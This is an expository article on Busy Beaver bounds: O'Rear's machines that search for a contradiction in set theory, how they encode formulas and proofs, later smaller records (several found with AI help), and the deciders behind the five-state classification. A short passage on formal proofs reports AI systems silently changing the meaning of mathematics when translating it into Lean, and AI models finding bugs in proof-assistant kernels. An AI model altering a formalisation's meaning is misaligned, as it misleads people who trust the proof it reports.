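Within two weeks of the first announcement, Stefan O'Rear showed that the direct search could give the smaller machine. In May 2016, Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* that O'Rear had a machine with 5,349 states that searches for a contradiction in set theory, and soon afterwards one with 1,919. A later version has 748 states, which BusyBeaverWiki dates to May 2016 and Riebel dates to 2017.

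These machines halt exactly when set theory is inconsistent, so the argument about the machine C_T in the previous section applies directly, without SRP or Friedman's unpublished theorem. O'Rear took the axioms and rules from Metamath, a system for writing proofs that a very simple program can check.

O'Rear also replaced Laconic with Not-Quite-Laconic, or NQL. Its only data are non-negative whole numbers, so it has no lists, and a procedure can't call itself. The compiler also works differently. O'Rear, writing as sorear in *metamath-turing-machines*, explains that it builds a "register machine", which keeps each variable in a separate counter, and then merges identical parts of the program.

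Riebel's bachelor's thesis examines the 748-state machine in detail. In *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, Aaronson calls the thesis "the first careful writeup" of O'Rear's result.

### Formulas as numbers

Since NQL has only whole numbers, the program has to store every formula as a number. It uses a pairing function, which combines two numbers into one so that both can be recovered. The pair (a . b) is a plus the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a + b. For example, (1 . 2) = 1 + (1 + 2 + 3) = 7. Every whole number is the code of exactly one pair.

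The formulas use variables v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, which stand for sets. The symbol ∈ means "is a member of". Each formula becomes a pair in which the second number gives the type of formula:

| Formula | Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vᵢ = vⱼ | ((i . j) . 0) | v₀ = v₀ is 0 |
| vᵢ ∈ vⱼ | ((i . j) . 1) | v₀ ∈ v₀ is 1 |
| if φ then ψ | ((φ . ψ) . 2) | "if v₀ = v₀ then v₀ ∈ v₀" is 7 |
| not φ | (φ . 3) | "not v₀ ∈ v₀" is 11 |
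| for all vᵢ, φ | ((i . φ) . 4) | "for all v₀, v₀ ∈ v₀" is 16 |

Formula 0 is always true. Formula 1 says that a set v₀ is a member of itself. A proof of this for an arbitrary v₀ would show that every set is a member of itself, which set theory easily refutes. An inconsistent theory proves every formula, so the theory proves formula 1 exactly when it is inconsistent. The machine therefore halts when it proves formula 1.

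### Proofs as numbers

The program stores each step of a proof as four numbers: a code for the axiom or rule, and three parameters that specify what to put into it. It then combines the list of steps into one number by repeated pairing.

For example, the number 15 represents a list with one step, (4, 0, 0, 0). Code 4 stands for the axiom "if (if not φ then φ) then φ". The first parameter gives φ, and 0 is the code for v₀ = v₀, so this step proves the axiom with v₀ = v₀ in place of φ. The axiom doesn't use the other two parameters.

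Every positive whole number represents some list of steps, so the program can go through all possible proofs by counting. It never has to reject a badly formed proof, because a step that breaks the rules adds the harmless formula v₀ = v₀.

The program keeps a stack of the formulas it has proved, with the newest on top. It doesn't clear the stack between proofs, since a proved formula stays proved. The stack is also a single number, made by pairing each formula with the stack below it.

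Modus ponens has code 1. It takes formulas from the top of the stack, and the first parameter gives the desired conclusion ψ. If these formulas include both φ and "if φ then ψ", the program adds ψ. For example, suppose the top of the stack holds formula 0, "v₀ = v₀", and formula 7, "if v₀ = v₀ then v₀ ∈ v₀", and the parameter is 1. The step adds formula 1, "v₀ ∈ v₀", and the machine halts. If set theory is consistent, the machine never proves formula 7.

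An axiom is built up on the stack in the same order as on some old pocket calculators, with the inputs first and the operation after them. One of the axioms is "if (if φ then ψ), then (if (if ψ then χ), then (if φ then χ))". The program produces it with 11 short instructions:

1. It adds φ and ψ to the stack and combines them into "if φ then ψ".
2. It does the same with ψ and χ, and then with φ and χ.
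3. It combines the last two results with "if … then", and then combines the remaining two.

A step has 18 possible codes, counting everything above 17 as one code. O'Rear's program works through all 18 cases at every step and keeps only the result it needs, whereas a programmer would normally make the program jump to the right case. This is much slower, but Riebel explains that it saves states.

The axioms are those of ZF without the axiom of regularity, because ZFC can prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, then so is this smaller theory.

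### How the variables sit on the tape

The transition table in Riebel's thesis, which belongs to the slightly smaller 745-state version, shows how all this looks on the tape. At the left is a program counter of 17 binary digits, which records the machine's place in the program. Two blank squares follow, and then the registers, which hold the variables. A register with value v is a block of v + 1 ones, and a single 0 separates it from the next register. If the counter is 36 and the first three registers hold 2, 0 and 3, the tape contains:

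`00000000000100100 00 111 0 1 0 1111 0 …`

The machine begins on a blank tape, so the counter starts at 0. The first 16 instructions each create a register with value 0, although the program uses only 12 of these registers.

After that, the machine repeats a cycle. It reads the counter's 17 digits from left to right, which takes it to the state that starts the correct instruction. The head then moves right to the registers, changes one of them by 1, and returns to update the counter. The machine has no instruction for adding or comparing two variables, so the program does everything by adding and subtracting 1.

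To add 1 to a register, the machine writes another 1 at the end of the block and moves the later registers one square to the right. To subtract 1, it removes a 1 and moves the later registers to the left. Subtraction is also the program's only test. If the register is 0, the machine leaves it alone and adds 1 to the counter. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 and adds 2 to the counter, which skips an instruction.

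### One line of the program, state by state

The main loop of O'Rear's program begins with these lines:

```
if (prooflist == 0) {
    prooflist = nextproof;
    nextproof = nextproof + 1;
}
```

`prooflist` is the part of the current proof that the machine has not yet checked, and `nextproof` is the number of the next proof. When the machine finishes checking one proof, these lines fetch the next.

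The assignment `prooflist = nextproof` takes up counter values 24 to 43. The machine can read a register only by counting it down to 0, so it has to make a spare copy first:

| Counter | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 24–31 | counts `nextproof` down to 0, adding 1 to two spare registers each time |
| 32–35 | moves one spare copy back into `nextproof` |
| 36–39 | sets `prooflist` to 0 |
| 40–43 | moves the other spare copy into `prooflist` |

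The third of these loops, which sets `prooflist` to 0, is the simplest to follow in full. `prooflist` is in the first register. By the time the machine has read the first 15 digits of the counter, it is in state 601. The last two digits then select one of four instructions, using three states that leave the digits unchanged and move right:

| State | If the digit is 0 | If the digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
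| 601 | go to 599 | go to 600 |
| 599 | go to 514 | go to 597 |
| 600 | go to 646 | go to 450 |

The four destinations start these instructions:

| Counter | State | Instruction | Next counter value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 514 | subtract 1 from register 1 | 38, or 37 if the register was already 0 |
| 37 | 597 | leave the loop | 39 |
| 38 | 646 | go back to the start of the loop | 36 |
| 39 | 450 | continue | 40 |

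If the register held 2, the counter would go through 36, 38, 36, 38, 36, 37, 39 and 40. The machine makes each jump by overwriting digits of the counter. For example, state 646 starts a group of three states that replace the last two digits with 00, which turns 38 into 36.

The loop uses 19 states, without counting those that carry the head back and add to the counter:

- 3 states choose the instruction.
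- 2 states cross the blank squares to the first register.
- 8 states subtract 1 and move the other registers.
- 6 states start the jumps and the move to the next instruction.

Other parts of the program also use most of these states. Ten loops in the table set a register to 0, and all of them share state 600. Once the states for reaching a register exist, a loop that sets it to 0 needs only two more states.

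The loop is unnecessary here because `prooflist` is always 0 already when the machine reaches it, but the compiler uses the same method for every assignment. O'Rear's notes list removing "redundant zeroing" among possible improvements.

### Where the states go

Sorting all 745 states in Riebel's table by their function gives these totals:

| Function | States |
|---|---|
| reading the counter to choose an instruction | 571 |
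| writing new digits in the counter for a jump | 83 |
| adding to the counter | 33 |
| moving past registers to reach the right one | 26 |
| choosing the digit of the counter where an addition starts | 13 |
| adding 1 to a register or subtracting 1 | 10 |
| creating registers and returning the head | 9 |

Only ten of the machine's states do arithmetic. More than three-quarters of its states make up the program, and they choose the next instruction. The program includes set theory's axioms as sequences of instructions for building formulas.

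A 17-digit binary counter has 131,072 possible values. If every combination of digits had its own path, the machine would need 131,071 states just to read the counter. The compiler reduces this to 571 by merging paths wherever the remaining instructions are the same. Repeating code therefore adds very few states, and O'Rear's program can work through all 18 cases at every step of a proof.

Only one of the table's 1,490 entries, for state 432 reading a 1, halts the machine.

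### From 748 states to 745

Riebel saved three states without changing how the search works. Swapping the two inputs of the pairing function reduced the machine to 747 states. The swap also changed the meaning of formula 1 to v₁ = v₀, which works equally well because a proof of it would imply that all sets are equal. Riebel then put the type first in the codes for formulas, which restored formula 1's old meaning and reduced the machine to 745 states.

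Most of Riebel's other attempts made the machine larger. The compiler has its own routines for pairing numbers and separating them. Replacing one or both with ordinary NQL code produced machines with 829 to 1,115 states, and using a different pairing function produced one with 898. Riebel also searched the finished 748-state table for unreachable states, duplicate states, and loops the machine can never leave, but found none.

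### What such a machine can prove

If Riebel's machine works as intended and ZFC is sound, N_ZFC is at most 745. Riebel states the result on the condition that the NQL compiler and the program contain no bugs. This matters because a single wrong state could make the machine run forever for a trivial reason, and ZFC could then prove that it never halts. Riebel suggested checking the compiler with a proof assistant. BusyBeaverWiki lists no formal verification for this machine or the earlier ones, though it does for some of the smaller machines built later.

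Even a verified machine gives only an upper bound, so it can't show that ZFC settles every machine with 744 states, or even with 100. The number of states depends heavily on the programming. O'Rear's search went from 5,349 states to 748 while its purpose stayed the same. When it had 1,919 states, O'Rear estimated in notes that combining most of the axioms into one long formula would save about half the states.

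The smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle also need not search for proofs, and might do something that looks much simpler. A commenter called Kevin on Aaronson's blog expected such machines to exist, but thought it would be harder to prove that ZFC cannot settle them. Another commenter, Nick Drozd, called 745 states "comically high" and guessed that the threshold is about 10 or even lower. Drozd doubted that anyone could get close to that number by writing a proof search in a programming language and compiling it.

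## How small the known unprovable machines have become

The smallest known machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle had 745 states in 2023 and has 215 now. Like O'Rear's machine, the newer ones search for a contradiction in set theory. Their builders saved states by compiling the search more compactly and running it on a simpler theory.

BusyBeaverWiki lists the records below 745 states. It relies largely on Aaronson's announcements and on the builders' own reports.

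| States | Date | Found by | Computer-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 636 | 31 August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 588 | 12 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none listed |
| 549 | 16 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none listed |
| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none listed |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none listed |
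| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq |

Aaronson (2024) announced the 643-state machine in *New comment policy* on the day Ridenour wrote to him about it. The 335-state machine is the least documented, since BusyBeaverWiki's only source for it is a message on the chat service Discord.

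### Better compilation

Wade's 432-state machine uses the same axioms as O'Rear's 748-state machine, so the reduction of 316 states came entirely from better programming and compiling. Wade wrote a new compiler to replace O'Rear's NQL.

O'Rear had expected savings of this kind. The notes O'Rear published with NQL list possible improvements, each with a guess at how many states it would save. One concerns an axiom of Metamath, "if φ, then for all x, φ", which is valid only if the variable x does not occur in φ, as when φ is "v₁ ∈ v₂" and x is v₀. Before using this axiom, the program has to search all of φ for x, and the search routine takes up states. O'Rear planned to replace the axiom with several others that need no search, and guessed that this would save 15%. Rewriting the pairing function to multiply and divide less often would, O'Rear guessed, save another 15%.

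Other ideas on the list rearrange the program's parts without changing its calculations. Moving a routine changes its counter values, which may let the compiler merge more paths. O'Rear suggested having a computer try many arrangements and keep the best one, for a saving of about 5%.

### Searching a simpler theory

A machine can search for a contradiction in any theory equiconsistent with ZFC, rather than in ZFC itself. Two theories are equiconsistent if a contradiction in either one could be turned into a contradiction in the other. This let O'Rear and Wade leave out the axioms of regularity and choice.

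The axiom of regularity requires every non-empty set x to have a member that shares no members with x. It rules out a set q whose only member is q, because q and its only member would both contain q.

Without regularity, a set like q may exist, but the remaining axioms of ZF can still pick out the well-behaved sets using the von Neumann hierarchy. Stage 0 is empty, and each later stage contains every set whose members all belong to some earlier stage. The empty set appears at stage 1, the set containing the empty set appears at stage 2, and the stages continue past all the finite ones. The set q never appears, because it would already have to be in an earlier stage.

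We can now translate any statement of ZF by changing "for all sets" to "for all sets in the hierarchy", and "there is a set" to "there is a set in the hierarchy". Every axiom of ZF becomes a statement that ZF without regularity can prove. For regularity itself, the proof is short:

1. Take any non-empty set x in the hierarchy, and choose a member y of x that appears as early as possible.
2. All the members of y appear earlier than y does.
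3. None of them can belong to x, because y was among the earliest members of x. So x and y share no members.

Logicians call a translation like this an interpretation of one theory in another. If someone found a proof of a contradiction in ZF, they could translate it line by line, inserting a proof of each translated axiom where the original used the axiom, to get a proof of a contradiction in ZF without regularity. These steps only rearrange symbols mechanically, so even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the method works.

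Gödel had already dealt with the axiom of choice in the same way. His hierarchy, the constructible universe L, grows more slowly than von Neumann's. Each new stage contains only the collections of earlier sets that a formula can define, and the formula may mention particular sets from the stage before. Every set in L can therefore be identified by the stage where it first appears, a formula that defines it, and the sets which that formula mentions.

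ZF defines an order on these addresses. Given infinitely many pairs of socks in L, the rule "take the sock whose address comes first" selects one from each pair, as the axiom of choice requires. ZF also proves the translated versions of all the other axioms, so a contradiction in ZFC would give a contradiction in ZF.

The two interpretations together show that ZFC, ZF, and ZF without regularity are equiconsistent. A machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF without regularity therefore halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

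Glazer's 230-state machine takes the idea much further. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) described its theory as equiconsistent with ZFC and "surprisingly 'small'", with what looks like a single axiom schema. A schema is a pattern that yields one axiom for each formula of a certain kind, in this case formulas with two variables plus any finite number of parameters, which stand for fixed sets.

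The replacement schema of ordinary ZF also uses formulas of this kind. If a formula matches each set x with exactly one set y, then by replacement the sets matched with the members of any given set also form a set. For example, the formula "y is the set containing x and p" has the variables x and y and the parameter p. Applied to the set {0, 1}, it gives {{0, p}, {1, p}}.

ZF needs several other axioms besides replacement, such as one that provides an infinite set and one that provides the set of all subsets of a given set. O'Rear's machine builds each axiom with a separate series of instructions, and it needs states to choose between them. A machine for a theory with one schema needs only one such series.

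### Why choice makes no difference to which machines a theory can settle

Equiconsistency explains why one machine works for both ZF and ZFC, but it doesn't show that N_ZF and N_ZFC are equal. Equiconsistent theories can prove different statements about halting. For example, the theory U from earlier adds to PA the false axiom that a machine searching for a contradiction in PA will halt. PA doesn't prove that axiom, even though the two theories are equiconsistent.

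The missing step for ZF and ZFC is that ZF proves "M never halts" is true in L if and only if it is true in the full universe of sets. This holds because whether a machine halts depends only on facts about the natural numbers, and L contains all of them, with the same addition and multiplication.

Suppose ZFC proves that M never halts. Translating the proof gives a ZF proof that M never halts in L, from which ZF can conclude that M never halts. So ZF can settle every machine that ZFC can. BusyBeaverWiki derives this from Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem, which also covers many statements more complicated than those about halting.

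The same reasoning applies to regularity, because von Neumann's hierarchy also contains all the natural numbers. Adding regularity or choice to the other axioms of ZF therefore doesn't change the threshold.

### AI and the records of October 2026

In a post on September 5, 2026, theHigherGeometer asked AI companies to "pour money into" shrinking the ZFC machine and suggested they look for a better way to compile it. theHigherGeometer gave the record as 549 states, although Wade had reached 432 a year earlier. By October 21 the record was 215.

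BusyBeaverWiki credits AI systems with help on three of the four October machines. Mira used OpenAI's ChatGPT to find the 254-state machine, and Ketchersid wrote the formal proof for it with Anthropic's Claude. Glazer used ChatGPT to find the 230-state machine, then GPT and Claude for the formal proof. Reshetnikov used Claude for the formal proof for the 215-state machine. It is unclear from these credits whether Glazer or ChatGPT thought of using a theory with a single schema.

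The formal proofs were as much of a change as the smaller machines, and came ten years after Yedidia and Aaronson's 7,910-state machine.

### What could go wrong without a formal proof

Riebel's warning about bugs also applied to later machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, a review of the year 2025, says only that Wade "claims to have proven" the result for 432 states.

If a programmer accidentally left out the replacement schema, the machine would search a much weaker theory for a contradiction. ZF can prove that this weaker theory is consistent, so it could also prove that the machine never halts, and the machine would give no bound on N_ZF. If the program instead accepted an invalid proof step, it might derive a false contradiction and halt.

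Running the machine is unlikely to reveal either mistake, because these machines are so slow that a faulty one would probably still be running when the test ended, just as a correct one would.

A formal proof about the finished transition table removes most of this worry. The proof assistant checks every step of the argument that connects the table to the theory, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced the table.

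### What a formal proof leaves to the reader

A proof assistant cannot check that the file's definitions of "Turing machine" and "ZF" match the usual ones. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give examples of AI systems changing the meaning of mathematics while translating it into Lean. For example, Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one.

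This mismatch would matter little for a Busy Beaver record. If the definitions and the final theorem are right, the formal proof can establish the result even if it takes a different route from the written explanation. People therefore have to read much less than the whole proof.

The proof assistant may also contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026, when people used AI models to find errors in several proof assistants. Some were in Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every Lean proof. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a formally verified checker for Lean proofs. Volunteers used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

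A less obvious problem is that proving the theorem "machine M halts exactly if ZF is inconsistent" doesn't always give a builder a bound. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) proved in Lean's logic that ZF is consistent, assuming only the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false). Lean can therefore prove the theorem even for the one-state machine in Aaronson's trick example, which moves along the tape forever and gives no bound.

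Bounding N_ZF requires ZF itself to prove that a contradiction in ZF would make M halt. A formal proof suffices if it shows by elementary steps how to turn a contradiction into a halting run, without assuming that ZF is consistent. Readers therefore have to check the method of the proof as well as the final theorem. The same applies to proofs in Rocq, which BusyBeaverWiki also describes as stronger than ZF.

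Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean can prove a statement about numbers or sets of numbers exactly when ZFC can prove it with the added axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Statements about halting are of this kind, so anyone who trusts Lean's theorems about Turing machines is in effect trusting this stronger set theory.

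### Machines for other theories

A machine built for one theory can also give a bound for a weaker one. ZF is much stronger than PA, and PA can prove that if ZF is consistent, then so is PA. If PA could prove that the 215-state machine never halts, it could prove Con(ZF) and therefore its own consistency. So N_PA is at most 215 as well.

ZF can settle whether some machines halt when PA cannot. For example, ZF proves that PA is consistent, so it can prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in PA never halts.

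These are the best bounds for four theories as of November 2026:

| Theory | Smallest known machine it cannot settle | Theory the machine searches |
|---|---|---|
| PA | 192 states | New Foundations |
| New Foundations | 192 states | New Foundations |
| ZF and ZFC | 215 states | a theory equiconsistent with ZF |
| ZFC with subtle cardinals | 493 states | ZFC with subtle cardinals |

#### Peano Arithmetic

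A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled asking O'Rear whether a machine built for PA would take fewer states than one built for ZF, and O'Rear answering that ZF was easier. One difference is that formulas in PA can contain expressions such as (x + 1) · y, which a program has to encode and substitute into, while the basic formulas of set theory contain only variables, "=" and "∈".

In February 2026 Matthew House, who writes as LegionMammal978, got around this by describing arithmetic in the language of sets. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reported the resulting 372-state machine. House started from Wade's 432-state machine and replaced its axioms of set theory with one schema that combines two principles:

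- Adjunction: for any sets x and y, there is a set that contains y and all the members of x.
- Separation: for any set x and any formula, there is a set of exactly those members of x that satisfy the formula.

This theory is much weaker than ZF, but it can interpret PA. The numbers are the same sets as in ZF, and adjunction forms the successor of each number n by adding n to the members of n.

Separation provides induction. Suppose 0 has some property and n + 1 has it whenever n does, but some number k lacks it. Separation gives the set of all numbers up to k that lack the property. If we define "number" so that such a set always has a smallest member, that member cannot be 0, so the number just before it has the property. But then the smallest member has it too, which is a contradiction. Addition and multiplication take more work to define.

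House's machine held the record for PA until October, when the 335-state machine for ZF overtook it.

#### ZFC with subtle cardinals

House also built a 493-state machine for a stronger theory, ZFC plus an axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, another kind of very large infinite size. The 215-state machine gives no bound for this theory, because the extra axiom makes it possible to prove that ZFC is consistent.

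House extended Wade's machine with the axiom of choice and a statement by Harvey Friedman. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Friedman showed that this statement is equivalent to the extra axiom over ZFC. The additions took only 61 more states. This suggests that most of the 432 states in Wade's machine handle the search and the basic rules of logic, and that a far stronger theory need not require a much larger machine.

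#### New Foundations

New Foundations (NF) is a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937 to avoid a contradiction in the simplest idea of a set, which is that every condition defines one. Under that idea, the condition "x is not a member of x" would define a set that belongs to itself exactly if it doesn't.

NF accepts a condition only if we can number its variables so that y's number is one higher than x's wherever "x ∈ y" occurs, and equal to x's wherever "x = y" occurs. The condition "x is not a member of x" fails this test, because x's number would have to be one higher than itself. The condition "x = x" passes, so NF has a set of all sets, which ZF does not allow.

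On November 16, 2026, a user called svennik-alt-account used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if NF is inconsistent. theHigherGeometer quoted BusyBeaverWiki's account of the result, which also compares NF with other theories.

The machine gives a bound for PA because NF is strong enough to do arithmetic. NF includes NFU + Infinity, which interprets Mac Lane set theory (MAC), which interprets PA. If PA proved that the machine never halts, it would therefore also prove Con(PA).

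The machine must also run forever, because if it halted, PA could prove that it does. It runs forever only if NF is consistent, which was an open problem for decades. Aperiodical Maths News (2024) reported that a proof in Lean had established NF's consistency.

The 192-state machine gives no bound for ZF because ZFC can prove that NFU + Infinity is consistent. The proof goes through MAC, a set theory that lacks the replacement schema. ZFC can use replacement to continue von Neumann's hierarchy past stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, through a second infinite series of stages. The sets built by that point satisfy all the axioms of MAC, so ZFC can prove that MAC is consistent. Mathematicians already knew that the consistency of MAC implies the consistency of NFU + Infinity.

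The new mathematics in November was the remaining step, from NFU + Infinity to NF. GPT-6 Astra found an argument that NFU + Infinity can interpret NF, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into a Lean proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the result was new and the argument differs from the earlier consistency proof by Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw.

NF is therefore no stronger than MAC. ZFC can prove that NF is consistent, and so can prove that the 192-state machine runs forever. ZF can prove it too, by the argument about L.

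The Lean proof that BusyBeaverWiki describes is about how these theories compare. The bound of 192 for PA also depends on the machine's table being correct, which has nothing to do with how strong NF is.

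## The complete classification of machines with up to five states

A machine that searches for a contradiction in T gives an upper bound on N_T. A lower bound requires proofs in T that settle whether each machine of some size halts. Mathematicians have settled this for every machine with up to five states, and the five-state proof shows that N_ZF is at least 6.

### Three and four states

Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth 'Busiest Beaver'* dates Radó and Lin's result for three states to 1965. Lin, Radó's doctoral student, had already described one of the main tools in a 1963 thesis. It detects machines that repeat the same steps forever while drifting along the tape. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states "seems to be entirely hopeless at present".

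Brady's 1983 proof for four states used a method Brady had introduced in the 1960s for listing machines without duplicates, and a new method for a family of non-halting machines that Brady called "Xmas trees". Brady examined long printouts of the remaining holdouts' runs until it was clear "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. Readers could not easily check this step, but Blanchard and colleagues removed the doubt by proving the four-state value again with a proof assistant.

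### The five-state champion

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Aaronson (2024), in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*, explains what it computes. The machine starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x according to its remainder on division by 3:

- If the remainder is 0, the next value is (5x + 18)/3.
- If the remainder is 1, the next value is (5x + 22)/3.
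- If the remainder is 2, the machine halts.

The values of x are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366 and 12284. The last one leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The machine runs for so long because the number of steps it takes for each value grows roughly with the square of x.

The hard part was showing that no other five-state machine takes more steps to halt. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this, because he suspected that some five-state machines encoded problems as hard as Goldbach's conjecture.

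In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who writes as Skelet, published a program that left only 43 five-state holdouts. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, so others could hardly check it. A few years later Joachim Hertel reported about 100 holdouts after settling 900 machines by hand, but Blanchard and colleagues could not find those proofs.

Tristan Stérin founded the Busy Beaver Challenge (bbchallenge) in 2022 to finish the classification in public. Hundreds of people took part, most of them software engineers or students. The project accepted a program's results only if a second person had reproduced them independently and someone had written a proof that the method was correct.

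### Listing the machines without duplicates

There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but most differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never use. Brady's enumeration, called tree normal form, avoids these duplicates by filling in each entry of a machine's table only when the machine reaches it. An empty entry means "halt".

The enumeration begins with an empty table, so the machine halts at once in state A, reading 0. The program then fills in that entry in four ways. The machine writes 0 or 1, and it either stays in A or goes to a new state, which the program always calls B. In all four cases it moves right, since a machine that starts by moving left has a mirror image that behaves the same way.

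Two of the four stay in A and move right forever. They never use another entry, so each one stands for all 21⁹ (about 794 billion) tables that begin with the same instruction. The other two reach state B, read a 0 and halt at an empty entry. The program fills in this entry in 12 ways, choosing one of two symbols, one of two directions, and A, B or C as the next state. It continues like this until every branch ends. It skips tables with no empty entries, because those machines never halt.

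| States | Machines that halt | Machines that never halt | Total listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 42 | 61 |
| 3 | 1,772 | 3,645 | 5,417 |
| 4 | 249,693 | 609,216 | 858,909 |
| 5 | 48,379,894 | 133,005,895 | 181,385,789 |

The program must determine whether a machine halts before choosing whether to fill in another entry, so nobody could know the exact five-state total until the proof was complete.

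### How the proof settles each machine

The proof passes each machine through a series of deciders. A decider is a program that always stops and reports "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". If one decider reports "unknown", the next one tries. Blanchard and colleagues give these results for five states:

| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram closed position sets | 6,005,142 | 0 |
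| Repeated-word lists | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata reduction | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted finite automata reduction | 17 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |

The 24 machines in the last row start by writing 0s. Once they write a 1, they behave like other machines that the proof settles with automata or, in one case, with an individual proof.

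#### Loops

The simplest way to run forever is to return to an earlier configuration, with the same state, tape and head position. Machines that repeat a pattern while moving along the tape are more common, and make up about 86% of the loops that this decider finds. One of them has this program:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | halt |
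| B | write 1, move left, stay in B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| C | write 0, move right, go to D | write 0, move right, stay in C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to E | write 1, move right, go to E |
| E | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, stay in E |

After 13 steps the machine has erased everything it wrote and is in state D. The next eight steps fit on five squares:

| Step | What happens | Tape afterwards | State afterwards |
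|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | | 0 0 **0** 0 0 | D |
| 14 | D reads 0, writes 1, moves left | 0 **0** 1 0 0 | E |
| 15 | E reads 0, writes 1, moves left | **0** 1 1 0 0 | A |
| 16 | A reads 0, writes 1, moves right | 1 **1** 1 0 0 | B |
| 17 | B reads 1, leaves it, moves left | **1** 1 1 0 0 | C |
| 18 | C reads 1, writes 0, moves right | 0 **1** 1 0 0 | C |
| 19 | C reads 1, writes 0, moves right | 0 0 **1** 0 0 | C |
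| 20 | C reads 1, writes 0, moves right | 0 0 0 **0** 0 | C |
| 21 | C reads 0, leaves it, moves right | 0 0 0 0 **0** | D |

The machine is in state D on a blank tape again, two squares further right. It will therefore repeat these eight steps forever.

The decider records each state with the symbol the machine reads there, so it doesn't need to compare whole tapes. For these steps the record is D0 E0 A0 B1 C1 C1 C1 C0, and the same sequence follows immediately. The decider also checks that the head is as far right as it has been whenever the sequence begins, so all the squares beyond it are blank. Each repetition starts further right than the last, so the head meets only squares the previous repetition visited and blank squares beyond them.

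The decider first runs with a limit of 130 steps, which settles nearly 97% of the listed machines. It later runs with a limit of 4,100 steps and, for two machines, 1,050,000.

#### n-gram closed position sets

The other deciders use the kind of argument described in the first section. They find a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration but no halting configuration, and that no step can leave. The set may include configurations the machine never reaches, which often makes it simpler to describe.

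The n-gram decider keeps only a snapshot of each configuration: the state, the symbol under the head, and the n symbols on either side. A three-state machine shows how it works with n = 1:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
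| C | halt | write 1, move left, go to A |

This machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and adds another 1 at each end. Its sweeps keep getting longer, so the loop decider can't determine whether it halts. It halts only if it reads a 0 in state C.

In the next table, "1 [B0] ?" means the machine is in state B and reading 0, with a 1 on its left and either symbol on its right. When the head moves, one of its new neighbours is a square outside the snapshot. The decider then tries every symbol it has already recorded in that position, which here includes both 0 and 1.

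| Snapshot | What the machine does | Possible next snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 [A0] 0 | writes 1, moves right, goes to B | 1 [B0] ? |
| ? [A0] 1 | writes 1, moves right, goes to B | 1 [B1] ? |
| ? [A1] 1 | writes 1, moves left, stays in A | ? [A?] 1 |
| 1 [B0] ? | writes 1, moves left, goes to C | ? [C1] 1 |
| 1 [B1] ? | writes 1, moves right, stays in B | 1 [B?] ? |
| ? [C1] 1 | writes 1, moves left, goes to A | ? [A?] 1 |

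The first row shows the machine starting on a blank tape. Every snapshot in the last column also appears in the first column, so the list is complete. None of them has the machine reading 0 in state C, so the machine never halts. If a halting snapshot had appeared, the decider would have returned "unknown", because the real machine might never reach it.

With one symbol on each side, this method settles 3,291,498 five-state machines. Longer snapshots bring the total to about 5.1 million. To settle another 887,093, the decider must also store on each square a short history of the head's visits, with the state and the symbol read at each. A different kind of history settles 182 more.

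#### Repeated-word lists

Some machines build long runs of a repeated block, such as 01 01 01 01 01. The repeated-word decider replaces such a run with a pattern like "01, three or more times", which covers infinitely many tapes. When the head enters the run, the decider checks two cases, exactly three copies and more than three. If the decider reaches only finitely many patterns and none leads to a halt, the machine runs forever.

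The decider works only with a suitable block length and number of copies. The contributors found these settings by a separate computer search and included them in the proof for each machine. The number of patterns ranges from 42 for the simplest machine to 143,181 for the most complicated.

#### Finite automata, with and without weights

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Finite automata reduction works backwards from halting, using an automaton that accepts every configuration from which the Turing machine eventually halts, and perhaps some others. If the automaton rejects the blank starting tape, the machine never halts.

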